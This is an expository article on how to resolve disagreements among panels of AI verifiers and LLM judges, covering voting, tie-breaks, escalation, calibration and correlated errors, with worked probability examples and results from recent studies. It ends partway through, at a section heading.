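# Resolving disagreement among AI verifiers: voting, escalation and the third opinion

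## Verifiers, verdicts and what counts as a disagreement

A *verifier* is a model, program or person that examines a piece of work and returns a *verdict* on it. The simplest verdict is accept or reject, though some verifiers choose from a longer list of labels. Developers and researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for much of this checking, and call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. One run of a verifier on one item is a *call*.

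A verifier may check an exam answer, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a reference in a paper. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether each cited source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. One of their test claims describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The citation passes on relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

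A verifier can run a program as well as read it. In one experiment in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), one AI agent wrote engineering code and a second wrote tests for it without seeing the source code. Only the tester could approve the final submission. The team separated the roles because agents that tested their own code had often submitted wrong programs. In 28.5% of the 249 failures the team analysed, the tests shared an error with the code.

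How hard a proof is to verify depends largely on its form. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI had its model also write each argument in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer program check a proof step by step.

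The consequences of a verdict also vary. If a judge grades a benchmark, the share of answers it accepts is the score. In reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, the verdict can be the reward. Leung and colleagues point out that training then reinforces whatever bias the judge has. In the coding experiment, the tester's verdict controlled a release. At ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, an automatic checker flagged references that might be invented, and the organisers rejected without further review every submission in which people confirmed one. The checker also raised many false flags, for example when authors had translated the non-English title of a real paper.

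A verifier makes a *false accept* when it passes wrong work and a *false reject* when it turns away correct work. These terms are clearer than "false positive", whose meaning varies between papers. Leung and colleagues use it for a bad citation that the judge accepts, while *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, uses it for a good citation that the checker flags. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false accept divided by the cost of a false reject. At ICLR, a false accept would leave an invented reference in the proceedings, while a false reject would throw out an honest paper and accuse its authors. ICLR had at least three people examine each flagged paper and allowed appeals, precautions that fit a low cost ratio.

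### Disputed cases and ties

Any one judge may have its own biases, so developers often use a *panel* of several verifiers that judge the same item without seeing one another's verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the hope that models from different providers make different errors, which would make a majority vote more robust than any single judge.

A *disputed case* is an item on which the panel's verdicts differ. A *tie* is narrower: a disputed case that the voting rule in use does not decide. A *tie-break rule* then fixes the outcome. The gap between the two can be large. Leung and colleagues built their answer key with a panel of six LLM judges, who failed to agree on 378 of 1,248 decisions. In 44% of those disputed cases a single judge dissented, and only 12% split evenly. A majority vote would therefore have left about 45 ties out of 378 disputes. (Leung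 and colleagues did not take the vote; a person settled every disputed case.)

When two verifiers disagree, majority voting always produces a tie. Requiring unanimity avoids this. ICLR ran two detectors of machine-written text over more than 75,000 peer reviews and notified the responsible editors only of reviews that both detectors flagged. It treated a review flagged by only one detector as unflagged.

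How often verifiers disagree also depends on how detailed their answers can be. Hamdi and colleagues asked three LLM judges to sort the 249 coding failures into categories, using as many labels as applied to each failure, and counted any difference between the label sets as a disagreement. The judges disagreed on 145 cases, or 58%, compared with 30% for the six citation judges. The tasks differ, but a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter, so the finer labels probably explain much of the higher rate with three judges. Partial scores also make disagreements harder to count. In 29% of the disputed citation decisions, at least one judge gave a partial score of 0.5, and the researcher has to decide whether that counts as disagreeing with a full pass.

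### Three senses of "independent"

Most arguments for panels rest on the word "independent", and people use it for three different properties.

Verifiers *run separately* when each reaches its verdict without access to the others' verdicts, so none can influence another. A panel has this property by definition, and it is easy to arrange. Running verifiers separately does not make their errors unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it "a tempting mistake" to infer statistical independence from the fact that votes do not affect one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and two verifiers that run separately may both be misled by the same ambiguous question or the same persuasive but faulty step in a proof.

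Verifiers may also be *built separately*, by different people from different materials. The classic test of whether this makes their failures independent dates from 1986 and used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, a simplified missile-defence problem, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, and 23 of them gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time. If the failures had been unrelated, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed together, but there were 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

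Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Their 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Majority voting still helped, reducing average failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Building programs separately is therefore worthwhile, but it does not produce the independence that the calculations assume.

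That property is *erring separately given the truth*. Once it is known whether an item is correct, A's verdict gives no further information about B's. In symbols, for correct work,

$$P(\text{A and B both accept} \mid \text{correct}) = P(\text{A accepts} \mid \text{correct}) \times P(\text{B accepts} \mid \text{correct}),$$

and the same holds for rejections and for wrong work. The condition "given the truth" matters, because two competent verifiers *should* agree more often than chance across a mixed pile of work: both are responding to whether it is correct. What the definition rules out is any tendency to be wrong about the same items beyond that.

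The usual probability arguments for panels multiply the verifiers' error rates together, which is valid only if this third property holds. When it fails, the verifiers have *correlated errors*, meaning they err on the same items more often than independent verifiers would. Correlated errors can greatly reduce the information a panel provides. Kohli estimates that nine judges from seven model families carried only as much information as 2.18 independent votes.

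### Two verifiers and a thousand items

Suppose a batch holds 1,000 items, 800 correct and 200 wrong. Verifiers A and B each accept 90% of correct items and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent given whether an item is correct. The experiments above suggest that this independence is optimistic, but assuming it gives the standard arguments their best case.

Either verifier alone would accept 760 items, 40 of them wrong, and reject 240, 80 of them correct. That is 120 errors.

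Now take both together. Each correct item has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of two accepts and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of two rejects, which leaves 0.18 for a split. For a wrong item the figures are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.32. Multiplying by 800 and by 200 gives the expected counts:

| Verdicts | Correct work | Wrong work | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 648 | 8 | 656 | 98.8% |
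| Split | 144 | 64 | 208 | 69.2% |
| Both reject | 8 | 128 | 136 | 5.9% |

Agreement is highly reliable here. Only 16 of the 792 agreed verdicts are wrong. The trouble sits in the 208 splits, and most of those, 144, concern correct work. It is natural to think that one accept and one reject cancel out and leave a fifty-fifty guess. They do not, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains why. In its odds form it reads

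$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{verdicts})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{verdicts})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{verdicts} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{verdicts} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the odds before anyone checks the work, here 800 to 200, or 4. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the verdicts fit correct work than wrong work. An accept has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A reject has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. Because the verifiers err separately, the ratios multiply, and after a split the odds are

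$$4 \times 4.5 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 2.25,$$

which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%.

One accept and one reject lower the probability that the work is correct from 80% to 69%. The probability stays above 50% because most of the batch was correct to begin with. It falls below 80% because a reject from these verifiers is stronger evidence than an accept: a reject divides the odds by 8, while an accept multiplies them by only 4.5. If the verifiers were equally good at recognising correct and wrong work, the two verdicts would cancel and the probability would remain 80%.

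When the same verifiers split, the chance that the work is correct depends on how much of the batch is correct. If 64% of the batch were correct, a split would leave a 50% chance that the work is correct. If half were correct, the chance would be 36%. *COMED* (2026), an experiment in which verifier models checked another model's answers, shows a similar effect. When the verifiers strongly disagreed with an answer, it was confident but wrong 66.0% of the time on average. In two of the settings, though, confident but wrong answers already made up more than 60% of all cases, so the disagreement explains only part of that figure.

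Anyone running a panel sees only the totals, 656, 208 and 136. Filling in the columns for correct and wrong work requires a sample of items with known answers. A low rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that the verifiers are accurate. In the HALLMARK data, two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, checked 1,119 citations. Both were right on 620, both were wrong on 274, and they split on 225. The split rate is 20%, almost the same as in the example, but 31% of their agreed verdicts were wrong, against 2% in the example. The main reason is that the two models rejected 53% and 70% of valid citations, while A and B reject 10% of correct work.

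### What can happen to a split

Something still has to happen to the 208 items.

A *vote* collects verdicts from more verifiers and adopts the most common one. A *default* fixes the outcome of a disagreement in advance. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs worked out the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. A *third verdict* comes from an *adjudicator*, a verifier that the panel's operator consults only on disputed cases. Hamdi and colleagues used one for their 145 disputes, instructed it not to follow the majority, and gave it *final authority*, meaning that its verdict replaced the earlier ones and nobody reviewed it. *Escalation* sends the case to a check that uses more resources, such as a stronger model, a tool or a person, as ICLR did when it passed flagged references to its area chairs and then to its program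 chairs.

A *test of the disputed point* checks the claim that the verdicts depend on. In *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), a program picks out two conflicting statements from different solutions to the same problem. A verifier first works out the fact in question, then compares both statements with it. The verifier does not see the vote or the proposed final answers, although the quoted statements may contain numbers from them. This is close to *blind review*, in which the reviewer is not shown the earlier verdicts. The adjudicator in the coding study, by contrast, read all three judges' labels and reasons.

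The last option is to *leave the case open* and report it as unresolved. LLM judges seem to avoid doing this even when they are allowed to. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, found that they under-used "conflicting" and the other undecided label relative to the dataset's own labels, which the study did not independently validate.

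## Why verifiers reach different verdicts on the same work

Verifiers can disagree about the same work for at least five reasons, sometimes in combination, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | The same verifier changes its verdict on identical input | Repeat the call or average |
| Different strictness | One verifier accepts more work, and most disputes run in the same direction | Calibrate the thresholds |
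| Different evidence or tools | The verdicts converge once every verifier has the same material | Share or fetch the evidence |
| A criterion with two readings | The verifiers agree on the facts but classify them differently | Rewrite the criterion |
| No settled answer, or a faulty reference answer | Well-informed reviewers still disagree, or they reject the reference | Leave the item open, or repair it |

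Getting another verdict on the same question directly addresses only disagreement caused by random variation. In the other four situations, the new verifier faces the same unclear threshold, missing document, ambiguous rule or bad answer key as the earlier ones.

### Random variation between calls

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a model judging an answer can accept it on one call and reject it on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but the output can still vary at temperature zero because of how providers batch requests and round numbers.

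Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a question's verdicts went against the majority. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Some of this variation may be due to the order of the two answers rather than chance, since the order also changed between trials. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart.

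Larger models can be unstable too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran several judges three times each on MT-Bench, a common chatbot benchmark. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Repeating calls is the natural remedy. In the running example, suppose verifier A's errors are purely random, so that on every call it has a 90% chance of accepting any correct item and a 20% chance of accepting any wrong one. Taking the majority of 11 calls on each item would then cut its 120 errors to about 3. If A instead always gives the same verdict on the same item, all 120 errors remain however many times the calls are repeated. A single pass through the batch produces the same expected totals in both cases, so the operator has to repeat some calls to find out which one applies.

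Real judges fall between these extremes. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 calls for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's majority over 50 calls. But the 50-call majority is the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge accepts a particular wrong item on 60% of calls, the majority of 11 calls will accept it about 75% of the time.

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judge models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's scores correlated less strongly with human ratings.

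Judges can make repeatable errors because of the order in which they see the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero with built-in reasoning switched off. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the 16 judges they ran repeatedly, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21, with the first answer's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split. Showing such a judge the answers again in the same order mostly reproduces the bias.

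Norman and colleagues also measured how often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels mark objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder set, so order effects do not always grow with difficulty. The usual precaution is to run both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ.

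A judge can also contradict itself when the form of the question changes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers on a five-point scale and compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. Some of these conflicts arise because the scale is coarse, since two answers that both score 4 count as a conflict if the judge prefers one of them. The comparisons were also inconsistent with one another in 15.22% of the small groups of answers tested. For example, the judge might prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

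Wang and colleagues reduced both figures, to 14.89% and 4.40%, by using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict. They averaged over a finer scale for scores and added the probabilities from both orders for comparisons. This recovers information that is lost when the model gives only a verdict, such as whether it was almost evenly divided.

### Different strictness

Two verifiers can read an answer the same way and still disagree about whether it is good enough. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, provides a clear example. For its expert-level questions, specialists broke the reference answers into 5,414 short claims. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then decided separately whether a system's answer contained each claim, and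 the majority verdict counted.

Claude accepted 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. To see what each judge contributed, Shaik and colleagues left out one judge at a time and checked whether the remaining two agreed. Two judges who agree already form a majority, so the missing judge would have decided the verdict only when the other two were tied. Cohen's kappa measures how much the pair agreed beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

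| Judge left out | Remaining pair | Pair agrees | Pair ties | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 and Claude | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.773 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude and Gemini | 78.0% | 22.0% | 0.579 |

Consistent differences in strictness explain most of these ties. Claude accepted 63.5% of claims and Gemini accepted 41.7%. If Gemini had accepted only claims that Claude also accepted, the two would have disagreed on 21.8% of claims. They actually disagreed on 22.0%, so in almost every dispute Claude accepted the claim and Gemini rejected it, whereas random variation would have produced disputes in both directions.

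Shaik and colleagues conclude that all three judges are worth keeping, because even the closest pair leaves 11.1% of claims undecided. The same table supports a less favourable reading. With three judges and two possible verdicts, every disputed case has exactly one dissenter, and that dissenter disagrees with both of the others. GPT-5.4 was therefore alone on only

$$\frac{14.0 + 11.1 - 22.0}{2} \approx 1.6\%$$

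of claims, compared with about 12% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. The majority verdict matched GPT-5.4's own verdict on more than 98% of claims, so GPT-5.4 alone would have produced nearly the same results.

This follows because, when three judges differ mainly in strictness, the majority verdict is the middle judge's verdict. Most of the tied claims would pass if GPT-5.4 were replaced with a second judge as lenient as Claude, and most would fail if the replacement were as strict as Gemini. The choice of third judge therefore sets the threshold for resolving ties, and the vote provides no evidence that this threshold is right.

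To calibrate the judges, an operator can count each one's false accepts and false rejects on items with known answers, then adjust the instructions or the passing score to suit the cost ratio. The closest available test of this approach concerns preferences between pairs of answers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges which of two responses was better overall, and also which one had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. (This figure leaves out two judges with severe position bias.)

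Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's assessments of the qualities and used labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each quality, so no judge had to look at the responses again. Average agreement with the reference labels on new items rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The approach is limited for checking factual work, however, because judges that chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Many of their disputes were therefore about the facts themselves, and a new threshold would not resolve them.

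### Different evidence or tools

Verifiers may disagree because one has evidence that the other lacks. For example, a person can clear a reference that the ICLR checker wrongly flagged by finding the paper's original title, even if that person is otherwise no better a judge than the checker.

Shaik and colleagues largely removed this cause by giving all three judges the same question, claim and answer. None of the judges received the source document, because experts had already checked the claims against it. If only one judge had received it, that judge might have found an error in a claim that the others had to treat as correct.

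*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how missing evidence affects agreement between AI judges. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. When the judges had the question, the official marking rules, the model answer and the candidate's answer, their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement fell to 0.57 without the marking rules and to 0.47 without the model answer. Removing the model answer also moved one score by 3.5 points out of 10.

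All three judges lost the same material in each test, so the result does not directly show what happens when only one verifier has it. The estimates are also rough because they rest on only 15 answers. But the drop suggests that some disputes arise because verifiers fill a gap with their own guesses, and the obvious fix is to supply the missing material. The operator can do this while keeping the verdicts hidden, so the verifiers remain a panel.

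### A criterion with two readings

The main purpose of the Thai study was to compare the models with people. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 answers, using the same four documents as the models. The examiners' agreement was 0.36, less than half that of the three models, and almost all of the gap came from three answers to one question.

The question concerned a company's liability for contracts made by its directors. In these three answers, the candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the exception for parties acting in good faith, which is decisive in the model answer. Under the marking rules, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7–8 if it is good. There is no rule for which category applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner treated the omission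 as fatal and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two gave them between 6 and 8.

On the remaining 12 answers, the examiners' agreement was 0.73, close to the models' 0.79. Random variation cannot explain the split either. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues reran the three models three times at temperature zero, an answer's scores typically varied by less than half a point, while the examiners were 4 to 7 points apart.

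The researchers then extended the test to 26 LLM judges. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them gave average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient examiners and the strict one. The remaining judge, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict examiner on two of the three answers.

The count does not show that the strict examiner was wrong. A majority vote is useful when there is a correct answer and each voter has some evidence about it. Here, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the missing section in each of the three answers, so the only open question was how to classify the omission, and the rules allow both classifications. The verdicts of the 22 models show which reading is more common among LLM judges, but only the body that owns the rules can decide which should apply.

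The group of 22 was also less united than it looked. On the answer that divided the examiners most, the three main models rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that neither side among the examiners had used. GPT-5.4 Mini counted towards the majority because it gave high scores, but it appeared to give them for a correct conclusion almost regardless of the reasoning. The models may also share tendencies from similar training, so their 22 verdicts may not be independent.

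Akarajaradwong and colleagues also note that developers often choose the judge that agrees best with a group of human markers. If two of three markers are lenient, this procedure filters out any judge that takes the strict view. That explains how a benchmark could inherit the majority reading, but not why so many of the models in this study favoured it, since the researchers sampled them across sizes and providers instead of selecting them for agreement with markers. Capability made little difference. When the models sat the examination themselves, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, yet both marked the disputed answers leniently.

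The remedy is to state the missing rule. Shaik and colleagues did this for their benchmark before any judge used it. One criterion required an answer to state that "downloads should be blocked", without specifying what should be blocked or where. The revised version specifies sensitive documents on devices that do not comply with company policy. A model flagged suspect criteria, a domain expert decided what to change, and an independent reviewer checked the revision. Most sets of criteria needed two or three rounds.

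### No settled answer, or a faulty reference

Sometimes the criterion is clear enough but the item has no single correct verdict. In one case that Cao and colleagues describe, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans and split 8 to 11. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. The judges saw the same strengths but ranked them differently, and nothing in the request established which mattered more. A twentieth judge would change the count to 9 to 11 or 8 to 12 without making either plan the correct choice. Recording the item as open preserves the useful information that each plan is better in one respect.

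Verifiers can also disagree because the reference answer is faulty, even when the item has a clear answer. Shaik and colleagues found criteria that required one specific example when many would do. One required an answer to propose raising the share of a programme's participants who become self-sufficient from 18% to 35% over five years. A judge following this criterion literally would reject a good answer with different figures, while a judge considering its purpose might accept it. The literal judge has followed its instructions correctly, so a vote between the two would not address the fault in the criterion. The team rewrote it to ask for any concrete, measurable goal with a timeframe.

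### When another verdict seems to help

Some cases appear to contradict the claim that a further verdict directly addresses only random variation. Shaik and colleagues, for instance, argue that a majority of three reduces the effect of any one judge's unusual strictness. This is true if the judge in the middle by strictness applies the right threshold. If all three are too lenient, the majority is too, and no one can tell from the verdicts alone.

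A new verifier may also settle a dispute because it can search a database that the others could not use. The original verifiers might well have agreed if they had seen the entry it found, and without that access, the new verifier's verdict would have added little. An operator who records only the third verdict loses the evidence needed to check it.

Ambiguous criteria are a harder case, because additional verdicts can reveal the ambiguity. If only the two lenient Thai examiners had marked the answers, their scores would have given little sign of the gap in the rules that the strict examiner's marks exposed. This is a good reason to collect several verdicts and review some of the disagreements. But it doesn't justify letting the next examiner's mark decide the candidate's score, because that examiner would have to choose between the same two readings.

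Even when the variation is random, one more call may help very little. If a judge gives its usual verdict on 86% of calls, the majority of three calls matches that verdict about 95% of the time. If it gives its usual verdict on only 60% of calls, the majority of three matches it just 65% of the time. Repeated calls conflict most often on these nearly even items, many of which may have no clear winner. When Yagubyan's two judges scored the answers separately instead of choosing between them, the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Enough repeated calls would still produce a stable majority on most of those questions, but when two answers are equally good, a stable preference for one is not evidence that it is better.

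## How often verifiers make the same mistakes

A panel can correct one verifier's error only if enough of the other members get that item right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how powerful this correction can be. His jury theorem concerns a panel with an odd number of members, $n$. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, and the members err independently. The majority is then right with probability

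$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

If panel members err independently and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the panel grows when $p$ is above one half, and falls towards zero when $p$ is below it. With members who are right 80% of the time, a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2% and a panel of nine 98.0%.

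A verifier has to be right more than half the time on correct work and also on wrong work. Verifiers A and B in the running example both are, accepting 90% of correct items and rejecting 80% of wrong ones. If a third verifier with the same rates joined them and all three erred independently, their majority vote would make about 43 errors on the thousand items, compared with 120 for one verifier. A majority vote of nine such verifiers would make about 5.

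The theorem requires verifiers that err separately given the truth, the strictest of the three kinds of independence described earlier.

### Effective panel size

To measure how far a panel falls short, a researcher can mark each verifier 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right. The correlation between two verifiers' marks is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The *effective panel size* converts the average of these correlations, $r$, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

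$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of $k$ independent votes has $1/k$ of the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the fraction is instead $(1 + (k-1)r)/k$, and $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges. At that correlation, two judges count as 1.44 independent votes and three as 1.68, so the third judge adds about a quarter of a vote. Nine judges count as 2.18 votes, and an unlimited number would count as 1/0.391, or 2.56.

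These fractions describe how much averaging reduces random variation. They don't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate the judges are and on whether pairs of judges or the whole panel make the same errors.

To see where correlated errors fall in the running example, suppose the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.391 both within the correct work and within the wrong work, while each verifier's error rates stay the same.

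| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Split verdicts | 208 | 127 |
| Share of splits that are correct work | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Agreed verdicts | 792 | 873 |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 16 (2.0%) | 57 (6.5%) |

The verifiers now disagree less often because errors have moved from disputed cases, where a tie-break rule could catch them, to agreed verdicts, which nobody checks. The operator might mistake this for an improvement. When the verifiers split, there is still a 69% chance that the work is correct, because the correlation removes the same proportion of splits from correct and wrong work. If the errors were more strongly correlated on wrong work than on correct work, a split would be stronger evidence that the work is correct.

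### Nine judges on ambiguous sentences

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on natural language inference, a standard test of reading. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it decides which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli took their most common label as the truth.

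On the main dataset, MNLI, the majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the majority vote, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

Kohli simulated a panel of judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, but with each judge's errors independent of the others'. The simulated panel reached 94% accuracy on MNLI, 22 percentage points above the real panel. The simulation used different error rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, to account for some items being harder for every judge. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap to this shared difficulty, or 13.5% when items are divided into ten levels instead of three. A better measure of difficulty might explain more of the gap, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what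 models find hard.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be less than one. The judges, which came from seven model families, gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges that all agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, compared with 9.1% here. Agreement was still informative, since accuracy on the disputed items was only 63.1%.

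The comparison with the best judge is harsh on panels because Kohli identified that judge on the same items used for the test. An operator would need labelled items to know which judge is best. The nine judges' individual accuracies average 67.5%, so the panel did about 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. Voting is a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know which model to trust, but it is a poor substitute for testing the models on labelled items.

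One limit of the 2.18 figure is that the answer key is debatable for some items. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If 45 annotators choose "neither", 40 choose "implies" and 15 choose "contradicts", nine judges that all answer "implies" are all marked wrong, although almost as many annotators chose that answer as the official one. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect a consistent and defensible interpretation.

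Kohli's other results suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective size rose to 2.67, which is still far below nine. On RewardBench, a test with fixed labels in which judges pick the better of two responses, it was 1.99. (There the panel was right on 92.7% of items and the best judge on 95.5%.)

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten human annotators would have an effective size between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison favours the humans because the human majority's answer is treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them share is not counted.

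The other limit is that all nine models predate the current generation, and newer models might share fewer errors or more. A larger study provides the best evidence on this.

### Repeated calls and different models

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models on work that is clearly correct or clearly wrong. The models checked 400 factual claims against evidence, 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Half of the mathematics solutions contained one planted arithmetic error. The researchers had slightly altered 157 of the programs and confirmed that each altered version failed an official test.

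Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were available through their providers' services. Each model judged each item four times, once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, answering only "approve" or "reject". This produced 174,384 votes.

Li and Hai report *latent* correlations, which are larger than ordinary correlations between verdicts. Their model assumes that each verifier forms an impression of an item on a continuous scale and accepts the item if the impression passes a threshold. The latent correlation is the correlation between these impressions. The verdicts correlate less strongly because reducing an impression to accept or reject discards detail. For verifiers that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37.

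Repeated calls to the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. The extra calls almost duplicated the first, so a majority vote of three barely reduced the error. Yagubyan's judges were less consistent, probably because the answers they compared were close in quality.

In Li and Hai's data, open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on correct work and 0.60 on wrong work. Changing the model is clearly better than repeating the call, but the models' errors are still substantially correlated. The corresponding ordinary correlation of about 0.37 is close to Kohli's 0.391, even though Li and Hai used different tasks, mostly different models and items with definite answers. Kohli's result is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of ambiguous sentences.

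The limited evidence on the newest models suggests that their mistakes are strongly correlated. Among the eight models from commercial services, the latent correlation on wrong work averaged 0.90 for fact-checking and 0.78 for misconceptions. The first figure rests on only 3 pairs of models and the second on 10, because Li and Hai could not estimate a correlation for a model that accepted or rejected nearly everything. This also excludes strong models that hardly ever err, so the figures describe only models that made enough mistakes to measure.

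Building a panel from different families turns out to be a weak safeguard:

- In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44 and the cross-family pairs averaged 0.39. The most similar pair of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective size fell to 1.93.
- Li and Hai found a *lower* latent correlation on wrong work within families (0.48) than across them (0.60). After they adjusted for ability and task, they could not distinguish the two.

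When verifiers from different companies make the same mistakes, the likely reason is that models of similar strength find similar things hard. An operator can learn much more about which errors two models share by testing both on the same labelled items than by looking at which companies trained them.

Asking the judges to reason before they answer has no consistent effect either. In Kohli's study, step-by-step reasoning raised the judges' average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Li and Hai compared the same pairs of models with and without reasoning, and found that it reduced the latent correlation among eleven open-weight models by 0.19 for fact-checking and 0.11 for misconceptions. It made no clear difference for mathematics or code, or for the eight commercial models.

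### The error that an unlimited panel keeps

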